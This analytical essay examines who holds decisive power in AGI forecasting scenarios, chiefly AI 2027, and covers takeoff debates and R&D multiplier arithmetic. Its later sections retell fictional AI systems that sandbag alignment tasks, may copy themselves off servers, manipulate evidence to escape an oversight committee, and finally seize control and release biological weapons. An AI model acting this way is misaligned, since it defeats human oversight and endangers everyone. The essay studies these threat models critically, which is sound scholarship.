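# Frontier AI companies as protagonists in AGI forecasting scenarios

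## The scenarios and how to identify their protagonist

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a committee of government officials and leaders of an AI company votes 6–4 on whether to keep using an AI system that the company's safety researchers distrust. Whether people stay in control of their future depends on that vote. *AI 2027* is one of several influential forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) written as stories in which a few people inside one leading company, along with a few officials, make the decisive choices.

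AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions, ranging from systems that can do most economically valuable work to systems that change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented a frontier company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and they put its competitors three to nine months behind it.

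Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work whether or not the public can use it, is important in these scenarios. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into products and workplaces and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. With electricity in American manufacturing, two to four decades passed between early adoption and productivity gains across the sector, though they warn against assuming that AI will be as slow. A forecaster who describes a capability's arrival is describing events inside a company, where only employees are present. Customers, employers and most regulators become involved when the capability spreads. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with the British government's AI testing institute before deployment,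 but the agreement covers only external deployment, so in May 2027 the British government still doesn't know what the company is running in-house. Some of what looks like a forecaster's judgement about who holds power may therefore simply follow from which stage the forecaster chose to describe.

### What a scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, offered as a forecast or a plan. Most AGI forecasting instead estimates a date. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many forecasters, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, who add that the site's criteria for AGI set a fairly low bar. Surveys of AI researchers also produce median dates, which vary with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate gave even odds of "high-level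 machine intelligence" by 2047. The median was 69 years later, in 2116, when the questions concerned the full automation of labour.

Neither kind of number includes an actor, so someone can accept even odds by 2047 and believe that legislatures, customers or one chief executive will decide the outcome. A story writer has to decide who takes each step. Kokotajlo and colleagues asked themselves "what would happen next", one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act for companies, governments or AIs in an imagined crisis. A method like this produces a cast of characters whether or not the writers intend to make a claim about who the main actors will be.

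Each added detail makes a scenario less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11 percent. *AI 2027* describes itself as one of many possible futures, and a note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart: a forecaster who gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and every other year less may still think that AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030. A late AGI would therefore not refute the scenario by itself. It also wouldn't change who makes the decisions, since the same committee could take the same vote five years later. The scenario's claim about who decides is separate from its claim about timing and needs its own evidence.

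Governments tend to use scenarios differently. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* contains five scenarios and states that they are not predictions. Their purpose is to help find policies that would work across a range of futures. GO-Science's June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, keeps the method and builds its scenarios from six "critical uncertainties". Planners can use a set of scenarios to consider what a policy would do in each. A single detailed scenario shows much more clearly how one event leads to another, but less of what might have happened instead.

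A plan is a list of things someone ought to do, and planners often leave out what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks this is a serious weakness. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and seeing where the story gets stuck. The group expects many proposals to fail this test. A plan that has gone through this exercise has dates and characters, as a forecast does, and readers can easily mistake it for one.

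### The main texts

Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. He wanted to tell the public what he thought perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, could already see coming. When he announced the series, he complained that almost nobody was "pricing in" what AI was about to do.

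*AI 2027* followed on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo (another former OpenAI researcher), the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. They gave it two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and say the work is not a recommendation.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. It is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction": adopting the plan is the recommendation, but the effects that follow are predictions. Alexander, who contributed some writing but is not a co-author this time, calls it a wish list and a road map in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

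Four people wrote both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, and *AI 2027*'s lead author used to work at the same company as Aschenbrenner. People who have worked inside a frontier AI company know things about its decisions that outsiders don't, but they may also overrate how much those decisions matter, as people in most lines of work do. If all three texts put the companies near the centre, that agreement deserves less weight than it would if three strangers had reached it separately.

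### The removal test

The protagonist of a scenario is the actor whose decisions most often determine the next step. An actor can be a person, a company, a court, a body of customers or, in these scenarios, an AI system. The removal test checks whether the next step would differ if one actor's decision were taken out and everything else were left as written. A background actor may appear at length, but its actions seldom change what comes next.

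Suppose a company called Larch finishes a model in March that can do most of its programmers' work. The chief executive decides to keep it in-house. In April a senator holds a hearing, the newspapers run the story for a week, and a regulator asks Larch for the safety tests. Larch replies that it has nothing to report because it has nothing on sale. In June, Larch's engineers use the model to help them finish a much stronger one.

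Removing the hearing, the newspapers or the regulator's letter from the story would not change what happens in June. But without the chief executive's decision, Larch would sell the model in March. Customers would use up computing power that had gone to research, the regulator would have a product to examine, and the stronger model would come late or not at all. The chief executive is therefore the protagonist, even though the decision takes up only one short sentence. If the regulator's letter had ordered Larch to stop work until officials had seen the tests, and Larch had obeyed, the regulator's decision would pass the same test, though the cast and length of the story would hardly change.

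The test has a known weakness, which also arises in law when asking whether harm would have happened "but for" someone's act. If a rival company would have finished an equally strong model in June anyway, removing the decision of Larch's chief executive affects whether Larch has such a model in June, but not whether one exists. Competition between the companies drives such a story, rather than any single decision. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the next step is described as "Larch has a stronger model" or "a stronger model exists", so the description has to be fixed before the test starts.

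Inaction is also hard to count. The regulator in the original version could have ordered a halt and didn't. If every failure to act counted as a decision, every actor with any power would be a protagonist, so it seems better to count inaction only where the scenario shows someone considering a step and declining it. A simple count of decisions can also mislead, because one choice that splits the whole story may matter more than a dozen that each slightly change the next month. The size of each choice's effect therefore needs recording along with the number of choices.

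The same test applies to real events, with more guesswork. An actor counts if it changed what a company trained, released, withheld or disclosed. A lawsuit that leads a company to publish its test results counts, but a hearing that produces only headlines does not. A story states the causes of its events, whereas the causes of real events have to be inferred from dates, documents and the reasons people gave at the time, and a company may prefer to present a forced retreat as its own idea.

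This criterion favors the companies. A boycott counts only once it changes a company's conduct, and a hospital that finds a good or terrible use for an existing model may change many lives without counting at all. The criterion is better for identifying who steers AI development than for identifying who decides how AI affects people's lives.

### Predicting, warning and approving

An author who writes a scenario in which insiders decide the outcome may be predicting this, warning that it will happen unless somebody intervenes, or approving of it because they think insiders are the right people to decide. *AI 2027* is explicitly a prediction, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. They evidently expected confusion, since they put a notice just before the two endings diverge to explain that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

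*AI 2040* is openly a warning. The AI Futures Project expects that if the race continues and the companies manage to control their systems, a tiny group, possibly one person, will command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Larsen told Axios, in its *First look* (2026), that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". Aschenbrenner is harder to classify because he openly admires the few hundred people who share his view of AI, many of whom are building it, yet maintains that no startup can handle superintelligence and forecasts a government project by 2027 or 2028.

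Different evidence bears on each position. Events can refute a prediction, but they refute a warning less easily, because people who heed the warning may prevent what it forecasts. If regulators step in after reading *AI 2027*, the scenario will have been wrong about them but may have succeeded as a warning. Approval depends mostly on arguments about legitimacy and competence, and someone could think that insiders should decide while expecting courts and voters to stop them. Evidence that outsiders have changed what companies do therefore weakens the prediction but has little effect on the warning or the approval.

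A picture of who decides can also spread without anyone arguing for it. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and society, developed the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary in comparative work on nations and their technologies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) quotes their definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which rest on shared ideas of a social order that science and technology could bring about and that would support both in turn. Put simply, a sociotechnical imaginary is a picture of a good future that institutions repeat in public until the arrangement of power in it looks natural. Barkett applies the concept to AI companies and observes that rival futures usually go unmentioned rather than being argued against.

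A frightening scenario and a hopeful one can share an assumption about who acts. That assumption could become part of an imaginary if companies, officials and journalists keep repeating it, although a single scenario by five authors is not an imaginary, and nobody holds up the race ending of *AI 2027* as desirable. The removal test works only on actors who are in the story, so a reader has to keep a second list of the regulators, courts, users and markets that one would expect to find in the real world but that the author has left out.

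## The theoretical case for putting one company at the centre

Some writers leave regulators, courts and users out of a scenario because they hold a theory of AI progress in which the important steps happen fast, inside one organisation, before anyone else can respond. Others may leave them out simply because they slow the story down. The theory took shape before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### From a small team to a large company

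In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Their posts became a book in 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which an AI improves itself until it is "way the hell smarter than anything else around" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). He thought this would take weeks or hours, but said his argument would hold equally well if it took two years.

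Yudkowsky argued that whatever produces improvements has historically stayed roughly constant itself. Evolution produces better animals, but the animals almost never improve evolution. Scientists produce better theories with much the same brains that the first farmers had. An AI that could redesign itself would break this pattern, because each improvement would also make it better at finding the next one. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which a chain reaction dies out if the pile is small but runs away if it is large enough.

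Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked, as an investor might, what would make such a business plan believable. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explained this outcome by arguing that most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools never sped up his own engineering enough for the cycle of improvement to sustain itself.

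Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the conditions that decide how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. Hanson argued that leads grow when past wins help to produce new ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when firms buy inputs from each other. Yudkowsky accepted this list and added to it, but disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI. He expected AI systems to differ so much in design that they could hardly exchange what they had learned, so an economy of AIs could not improve together. Hanson replied that commercial developers converge on standards, and that an AI would need a vast stock of accumulated human knowledge, which no AI working alone could assemble from scratch.

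Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described large language models very well. The models learn from roughly an internet's worth of text, which is close to what Hanson had in mind, but a single model can do many different jobs, as Yudkowsky expected. Computing power was the bigger surprise. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* observed that it has mattered far more than Yudkowsky's models allowed, often about as much as better algorithms. Yudkowsky's protagonist could have been a handful of people with a deep insight, but only a very large company or a state can run a project that needs enormous data centres.

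Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are great enough for it to achieve complete world domination, whether or not it does so. Hanson reviewed the book and again doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, according to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book.

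The next instalment, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), prompted a discussion of how large a jump this would take. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. (The team would produce $10 trillion, and the world produced a little under $80 trillion that year.) He also thought that governments would be more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than to let it take everyone else's. In the later scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026, so it would need only a 250-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

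### Five premises and what follows from them

The modern argument for a company protagonist has five premises:

1. A few companies hold most of the computing power that frontier models require.
2. AI speeds up AI research.
3. Companies use their best models internally before they sell them.
4. Secrecy hides those models from outsiders.
5. Outside institutions react more slowly than the models improve.

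People often accept or reject these as a package, but they support different conclusions.

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Only a few companies can build the next frontier model | Concentrated computing power |
| One company pulls away from the others | AI speeding up research, internal use first, and enough secrecy to prevent copying |
| Outsiders learn about a system too late to influence its use | Internal use first, and secrecy towards the public |
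| Outsiders who do know still cannot change the next step | Institutions that react more slowly than the models improve |

A company can be the protagonist of a scenario even if it has no prospect of ruling the world. If outsiders don't know what it is doing, or can't act in time, its decisions determine what happens next, even when two rivals are close behind. A decisive strategic advantage also requires the company to get far ahead of its rivals, which is much harder to establish.

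None of the five premises identifies who makes decisions inside the company. They would be equally true if a chief executive, a board, a few hundred engineers who could walk out, or the AI itself were in charge. A story about a small committee needs a sixth premise, that control within the company is also concentrated, and writers usually assume it without argument.

### How much progress fits into a twelve-month rulemaking

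The fifth premise compares speeds, so it depends on how fast the models improve. *AI 2027* measures this with the AI R&D progress multiplier. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading project. One uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research, meaning the search for ways to get more capability out of the same computing power. The other does not use AI for this. Neither significantly expands its computing power. If the first achieves in one week what the second achieves in five, the multiplier is 5. The measure covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments, so engineers writing code ten times faster does not produce a multiplier of 10.

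The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, so it is larger than the speed-up in AI progress overall. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, combines the two sources of progress in a measure called effective compute: how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model. A model trained with twice the computing power, on algorithms that need half as much, represents a fourfold increase. Because the two gains multiply, their growth rates add. Let *s* be the share of progress that normally comes from algorithms and *m* the multiplier. If computing power keeps growing at its usual speed, then

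overall pace = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*

In *AI 2027*, *s* is about one half, and the multiplier reaches ten by mid-2027. The overall pace is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5 times the old one. If a government agency starts writing a rule at that point and takes 12 months, the company will have made ten years' worth of algorithmic progress at the old pace, and five and a half years' worth of total progress, by the time the rule is finished.

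If better algorithms and extra computing power each double effective compute in an ordinary year, the year's gain is fourfold, or two doublings. With a multiplier of ten on algorithmic progress, algorithms contribute ten doublings in a year and computing power still contributes one. Those eleven doublings would take five and a half years at the ordinary rate.

Researchers may run out of things to find before then. *AI 2027* includes an illustration in which the multiplier is 100 and the cost of training a model of GPT-4's class halves only five to ten times in total before progress levels off. A full year at a tenfold multiplier would use up all of those halvings, even if there were ten. The multiplier measures the speed of research, so the agency can't tell from it how much progress the company will have made by the end of the year.

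METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic is an overall pace of twice the old one. At that pace, the 12-month rulemaking spans what used to be two years of total progress. If the whole acceleration came from algorithms, the algorithmic multiplier would be 3, and the same 12 months would span what used to be three years of algorithmic progress. Overall, the agency is about as badly placed as one that used to take two years to write a rule, which is a familiar handicap. At 5.5 times the old pace, it is in the position of one that used to take five and a half years.

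So the premise that institutions are too slow is weak at today's measured pace and becomes strong only if the multiplier keeps rising, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. They estimate a multiplier of 5 for an AI that can replace the best human coder, 25 for one that can replace the best human AI researcher, 250 for one vastly better than any researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence. They estimate that the last of these steps would take human researchers 95 years without AI help, with an 80 percent interval from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if the first of these AIs arrives in March 2027, their interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

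Evidence from 2026 supports the early part of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent. All of the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. The premise that AI speeds up AI research is therefore much better supported than when they published the scenario, although the estimate covers only one company and doesn't settle whether the acceleration will continue.

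### Whether a lead lasts

*AI 2027*'s lead author has shared Hanson's doubts about a single winner, but in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that one project could win even if AI progress were gradual and widely shared. He granted that the future might look like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, because new warships and aircraft kept making old fleets useless. A lead of three years should therefore be enough if progress is 10 times faster, or about four months if it is 100 times faster.

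Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how a company might get such a lead. Every project can use public discoveries as well as its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries has the most ideas to work with, so it adds new ones faster. It can pull ahead even if the rest of the world combined discovers more. Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" at some point and stop sharing their discoveries. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

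He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year, so the lead is three years. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 1,000 a year, and the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo compared this to two cars joining a motorway with a strong wind behind both. The distance between them grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead in time, unless the leader produces a large part of that progress itself.

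This correction makes the dispute about one number, the leader's share of all relevant research. Kokotajlo thought that a 30 percent share for a single corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still be enough. Concentrated computing power and secrecy raise the share, while published papers, staff who change employers, models that anyone can download and theft lower it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and maybe the model itself.

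If the leader keeps a steady six-month lead over its nearest rival, the middle of the range in *AI 2027*, the gap in ability still grows as progress speeds up. At 5.5 times the old pace, six months brings nearly three years' worth of ordinary progress. Any answer to whether that is enough to dominate others is a guess based on naval history. By the removal test, one company belongs at the centre of the story only if something irreversible happens in the six months before a rival builds the same model.

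### Chips, money and customers

Economists have a general reason to doubt that automation will cause explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that when production requires many inputs, the ones that are hard to improve limit the gains from improving the others. In AI research, the most likely limit is computing power. If a company can design ten times as many experiments but has no more chips to run them on, it gains little beyond a better choice of which to run.

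Kokotajlo and Lifland take the objection seriously. In the typical company they describe, the chips are already busy running one team's experiments while another team writes code. They assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but estimate that research speeds up only fivefold. A simple calculation suggests that even this may be generous. If coding takes up half of a research cycle and becomes 100 times faster while everything else stays the same, the cycle runs about twice as fast. For a fivefold gain, coding would have to take up about four fifths of the cycle. They reach their higher estimate by adding other benefits, such as a freer choice of which projects receive the chips, and they say that they don't know the true figure.

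80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the supply of chips already roughly doubles every year. If every company's stock doubles each year, a company with half the leader's chips is about one year behind on computing power. The article also reports that few people still think an overnight intelligence explosion is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. A feedback loop that unfolds over months remains possible.

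Scarce chips keep small rivals out, which supports the idea that only a few companies can build the next model, but they also make those companies dependent on others. Hanson wrote in 2008 that when firms need inputs from one another, part of the winner's gain goes to its suppliers. A chipmaker that allocates its output to another customer, or an official who blocks an export, can change what a company trains. Investors can too. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could survive for about five years on investors' money without selling much, and pointed to DeepMind, which was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year. OpenBrain's computing bill is 40 times that loss. Its 2026 revenue of $35 billion is nearly as large as the bill, and without customers it would have to find that money elsewhere.

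The same pressure affects whether companies use their best models internally first. Kokotajlo's list of things that might shorten a lead begins with the income a company loses by not selling its innovations. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 once competitors' public models have caught up with its previous model. It starts to hold back its strongest model only in January 2027, when that model can triple the speed of its research. This seems reasonable, because a company has an incentive to withhold a model when the faster research is worth more than the sales the model would bring in. The premise that companies use their best models internally first is therefore stronger when those models speed up research more, and weaker when a rival is about to release something just as good.

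### Gradual takeoff and slow adoption

Christiano became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff after Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his test, which is that world output will double over some complete four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson puts the present doubling time at 15 years and says it is steady because most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. If Christiano is right, there will be several years of very fast growth before anything stranger happens, and by then governments, armies and rival firms would all have capable AI of their own. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano wrote that he would be quite surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

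Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. His test also measures world output, which may be a poor guide to events inside a company. For example, an AI could replace a company's researchers in 2027, other industries could take years to make use of its successors, and world output could then double between 2029 and 2033. Christiano's test would count this as a slow takeoff, even though the company had been far ahead of everyone for years. Gradual growth in output is evidence against a single protagonist only if the abilities that matter spread just as gradually.

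Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that abilities spread slowly too. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates the invention of new methods from the development of useful products and from adoption. It argues that adoption can move only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change their habits, and that it moves even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It also distinguishes what a system can do from the power it gives anyone over the world. In their view, an invention inside a company determines fairly little, because hospitals, employers, insurers and regulators later make thousands of decisions about where to use it and under what conditions.

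Someone could accept nearly all of this and still put a company at the centre. An AI company can use its own models to run experiments without a hospital's approval or a change in insurance rules, so the usual obstacles to adoption are lowest in the one industry that makes AI better. Some uses also need no cooperation from the people they affect. For example, an AI system could hack a bank that hasn't adopted AI. But these replies apply only to research and attacks. They don't show that a company could run an economy, cure a disease or staff a factory without the consent of many outsiders, and a scenario in which all of that happens within months needs a separate argument for each. Rapid progress in 2026 is evidence about how soon new abilities arrive and how fast they improve, but it doesn't bear on most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption.

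### Secrecy and the speed of outsiders

A short exchange near the end of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky illustrates the last two premises. Hanson remarked that if a foom took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". Both assumed that outsiders could act if they knew about the AI.

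A company has to keep its secrets from both its rivals and the public, and it may fail with one while succeeding with the other. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders, the immediate team, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do, but the public and most regulators do not. This secrecy doesn't protect the company's lead over China, but it keeps voters, courts and customers from reacting.

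Sarma and colleagues give a less dramatic reason why outsiders may remain uninformed. They think the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the companies are best placed to measure it. The companies may be reluctant to share the figures because of competitors and regulators, and outsiders would then have to infer them far less reliably from indirect signs. However, METR, an outside organisation, published a rough estimate of this speedup at Anthropic while it was still under way, which weakens the strongest version of the premise.

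How much such a multiplier limits outsiders depends on the kind of action they take. A technical standard, like a rule, takes months of evidence, drafting and consultation, so a multiplier of ten makes it obsolete on arrival. An order to stop is barely affected, because an official with the legal power could issue one in an afternoon without understanding the model. AI 2027 seems to reflect this difference, since OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". As the models speed up, a president who can act on a briefing remains in the story after any legislature or regulator that has to build a case has dropped out.

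## Close reading: whose decisions move AI 2027

*AI 2027* runs from mid-2025 to October 2027, then splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending, both of which continue to 2030. Most of the plot depends on what happens to OpenBrain's most capable model: whether the company trains it, who may use it and who knows about it. This is therefore the most useful way to describe the next step when applying the removal test.

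### The road to a secret model

In late 2025, OpenBrain's leaders make the first important decision, which is to concentrate on models that are good at AI research. The resulting model, Agent-1, makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026. Without this decision, OpenBrain would have a good commercial model and an ordinary pace of research. But a rival might have made the same choice. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release models close to the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January, so removing OpenBrain's decision would probably only delay the plot by about six months.

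OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 in January 2027 has larger effects. The safety team has found that the model might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there, and OpenBrain "responsibly" decides not to release it. AI 2027 itself puts the word in quotation marks and adds that the company wants the model for its own research anyway. Safety researchers had worried for years about a company speeding up its research with a model that outsiders can't examine, and OpenBrain uses their concern as a reason not to inform the public.

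According to a footnote in AI 2027, 200 people at OpenBrain know what Agent-2 can do, including 140 who work on capabilities and ten who work on alignment. Fifty government officials, 15 of them from the White House, also know, as do several Chinese spies. The decision to withhold Agent-2 clearly passes the removal test, because releasing it in January would have given customers, journalists and legislators nine months to react before the crisis in October.

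In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. Without this briefing, little would change at first, but the company's good relations with the White House matter in July, when its rivals ask for regulation and find that the President is already on OpenBrain's side. Somebody also proposes nationalising the company, but the President's advisers, who are technology industry leaders, object that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. His inaction counts as a decision because he considers nationalisation and declines it. Under nationalisation, officials rather than executives would have decided what to do with the next model.

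China's leaders also pass the test. In mid-2026 the General Secretary starts to merge the country's AI research into a group led by its top company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers take less than two hours to steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explained that China had been well behind and that the theft makes the race close. Without it, OpenBrain's leaders would lose their best argument against pausing in the autumn, which is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage, and the plot would be much the same without them.

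OpenBrain's decision to release Agent-3-mini in July 2027 fails the test. The company responds to its rivals' new products by announcing that it has achieved AGI and selling a cheaper version of its best model. For ordinary people this is the biggest event of the year. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and a tenth of Americans come to think of an AI as a close friend. But OpenBrain builds Agent-4 with the full Agent-3, which it has kept in-house since March, so Agent-4 would presumably arrive in September with or without the release.

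By this point, everyone whose decisions have changed the course of OpenBrain's best model has had access to information from inside the company, including the Chinese leadership, which gets it through spies. Rival companies influence what OpenBrain sells but not what it builds next. OpenBrain puts both Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini on sale in response to competitors.

### The memo, the leak and the vote

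Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, which make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned, meaning it has goals other than those its makers tried to give it. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to check it, and Agent-3 notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings. This would make sense if Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. The safety team writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, so they keep Agent-4 working.

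In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee made up of several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders. The committee might have been created without the leak, because officials were already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power, but it would probably have come later. A month's delay would have given Agent-4 another four years' worth of algorithmic progress at the old pace. The whistleblower therefore passes the test, and so does Agent-3, because without its finding there might have been no memo to leak.

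The committee hears from the worried researchers and from colleagues who think the evidence is inconclusive. OpenBrain's chief executive "feigns neutrality" and proposes a compromise, with more safety training and better monitoring but almost no loss of speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would reverse either result. In the race ending an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, while in the slowdown ending people begin to settle the solar system. AI 2027 doesn't identify the two members or say whether they work for the company or the government.

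AI 2027 attributes the vote in its slowdown ending to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears. But both endings start from the same October, with the same leak and the same angry public, so public pressure alone cannot explain why the votes differ.

Public anger could still matter a great deal. If each of the ten committee members independently has a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down, six or more will vote that way about 17 percent of the time. If public anger raises each member's chance to 60 percent, that rises to about 63 percent. The public would have almost quadrupled the chance of a slowdown without casting a vote, but under the removal test, applied to a single finished story, only the committee would get credit. These numbers are only an illustration, since real committee members influence each other, but outside pressure is most likely to be decisive when a vote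 is as close as 6–4.

The vote also decides less than it appears to, because it separates survival from extinction only under two technical assumptions. The first is that Agent-4 is dangerous, since continuing to use a trustworthy model would have done no harm. The second is that a few months of extra work are enough to build a safe replacement. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but had trouble making it seem realistic because the countries involved would have had to cooperate too well. He agreed with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should in the published ending. If alignment had taken two years, the same six votes would have produced only a short delay. Two people can determine everyone's future in this story because AI 2027 makes a short delay both necessary and sufficient to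 solve alignment.

### Where the AI takes over as protagonist

In the race ending, human decisions stop mattering within about two months of the vote. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and ignores OpenBrain's written specification of the goals and rules its models should follow. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop it and makes sure none appears, and the delighted committee gives it more autonomy.

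The removal test points to two actors here. The committee's grant of autonomy passes because Agent-5 would have less power without it. Agent-5's manipulation of the evidence also passes, because the committee would not have made the grant otherwise. When one actor controls what another knows, it seems reasonable to treat the first as the protagonist, even if the second formally makes the decision. On that reading, the AI takes over in November 2027. Humans could still switch it off for a while, and AI 2027 gives December as probably the last month when they had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

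People keep their official positions for much longer. In 2028 officials still have to approve high-level decisions, but they almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. The two sides end the resulting arms race in 2029 by agreeing to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of the AIs that designed it. In 2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons. Lifland thinks the outcome is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, and that biological weapons are just one way it could happen.

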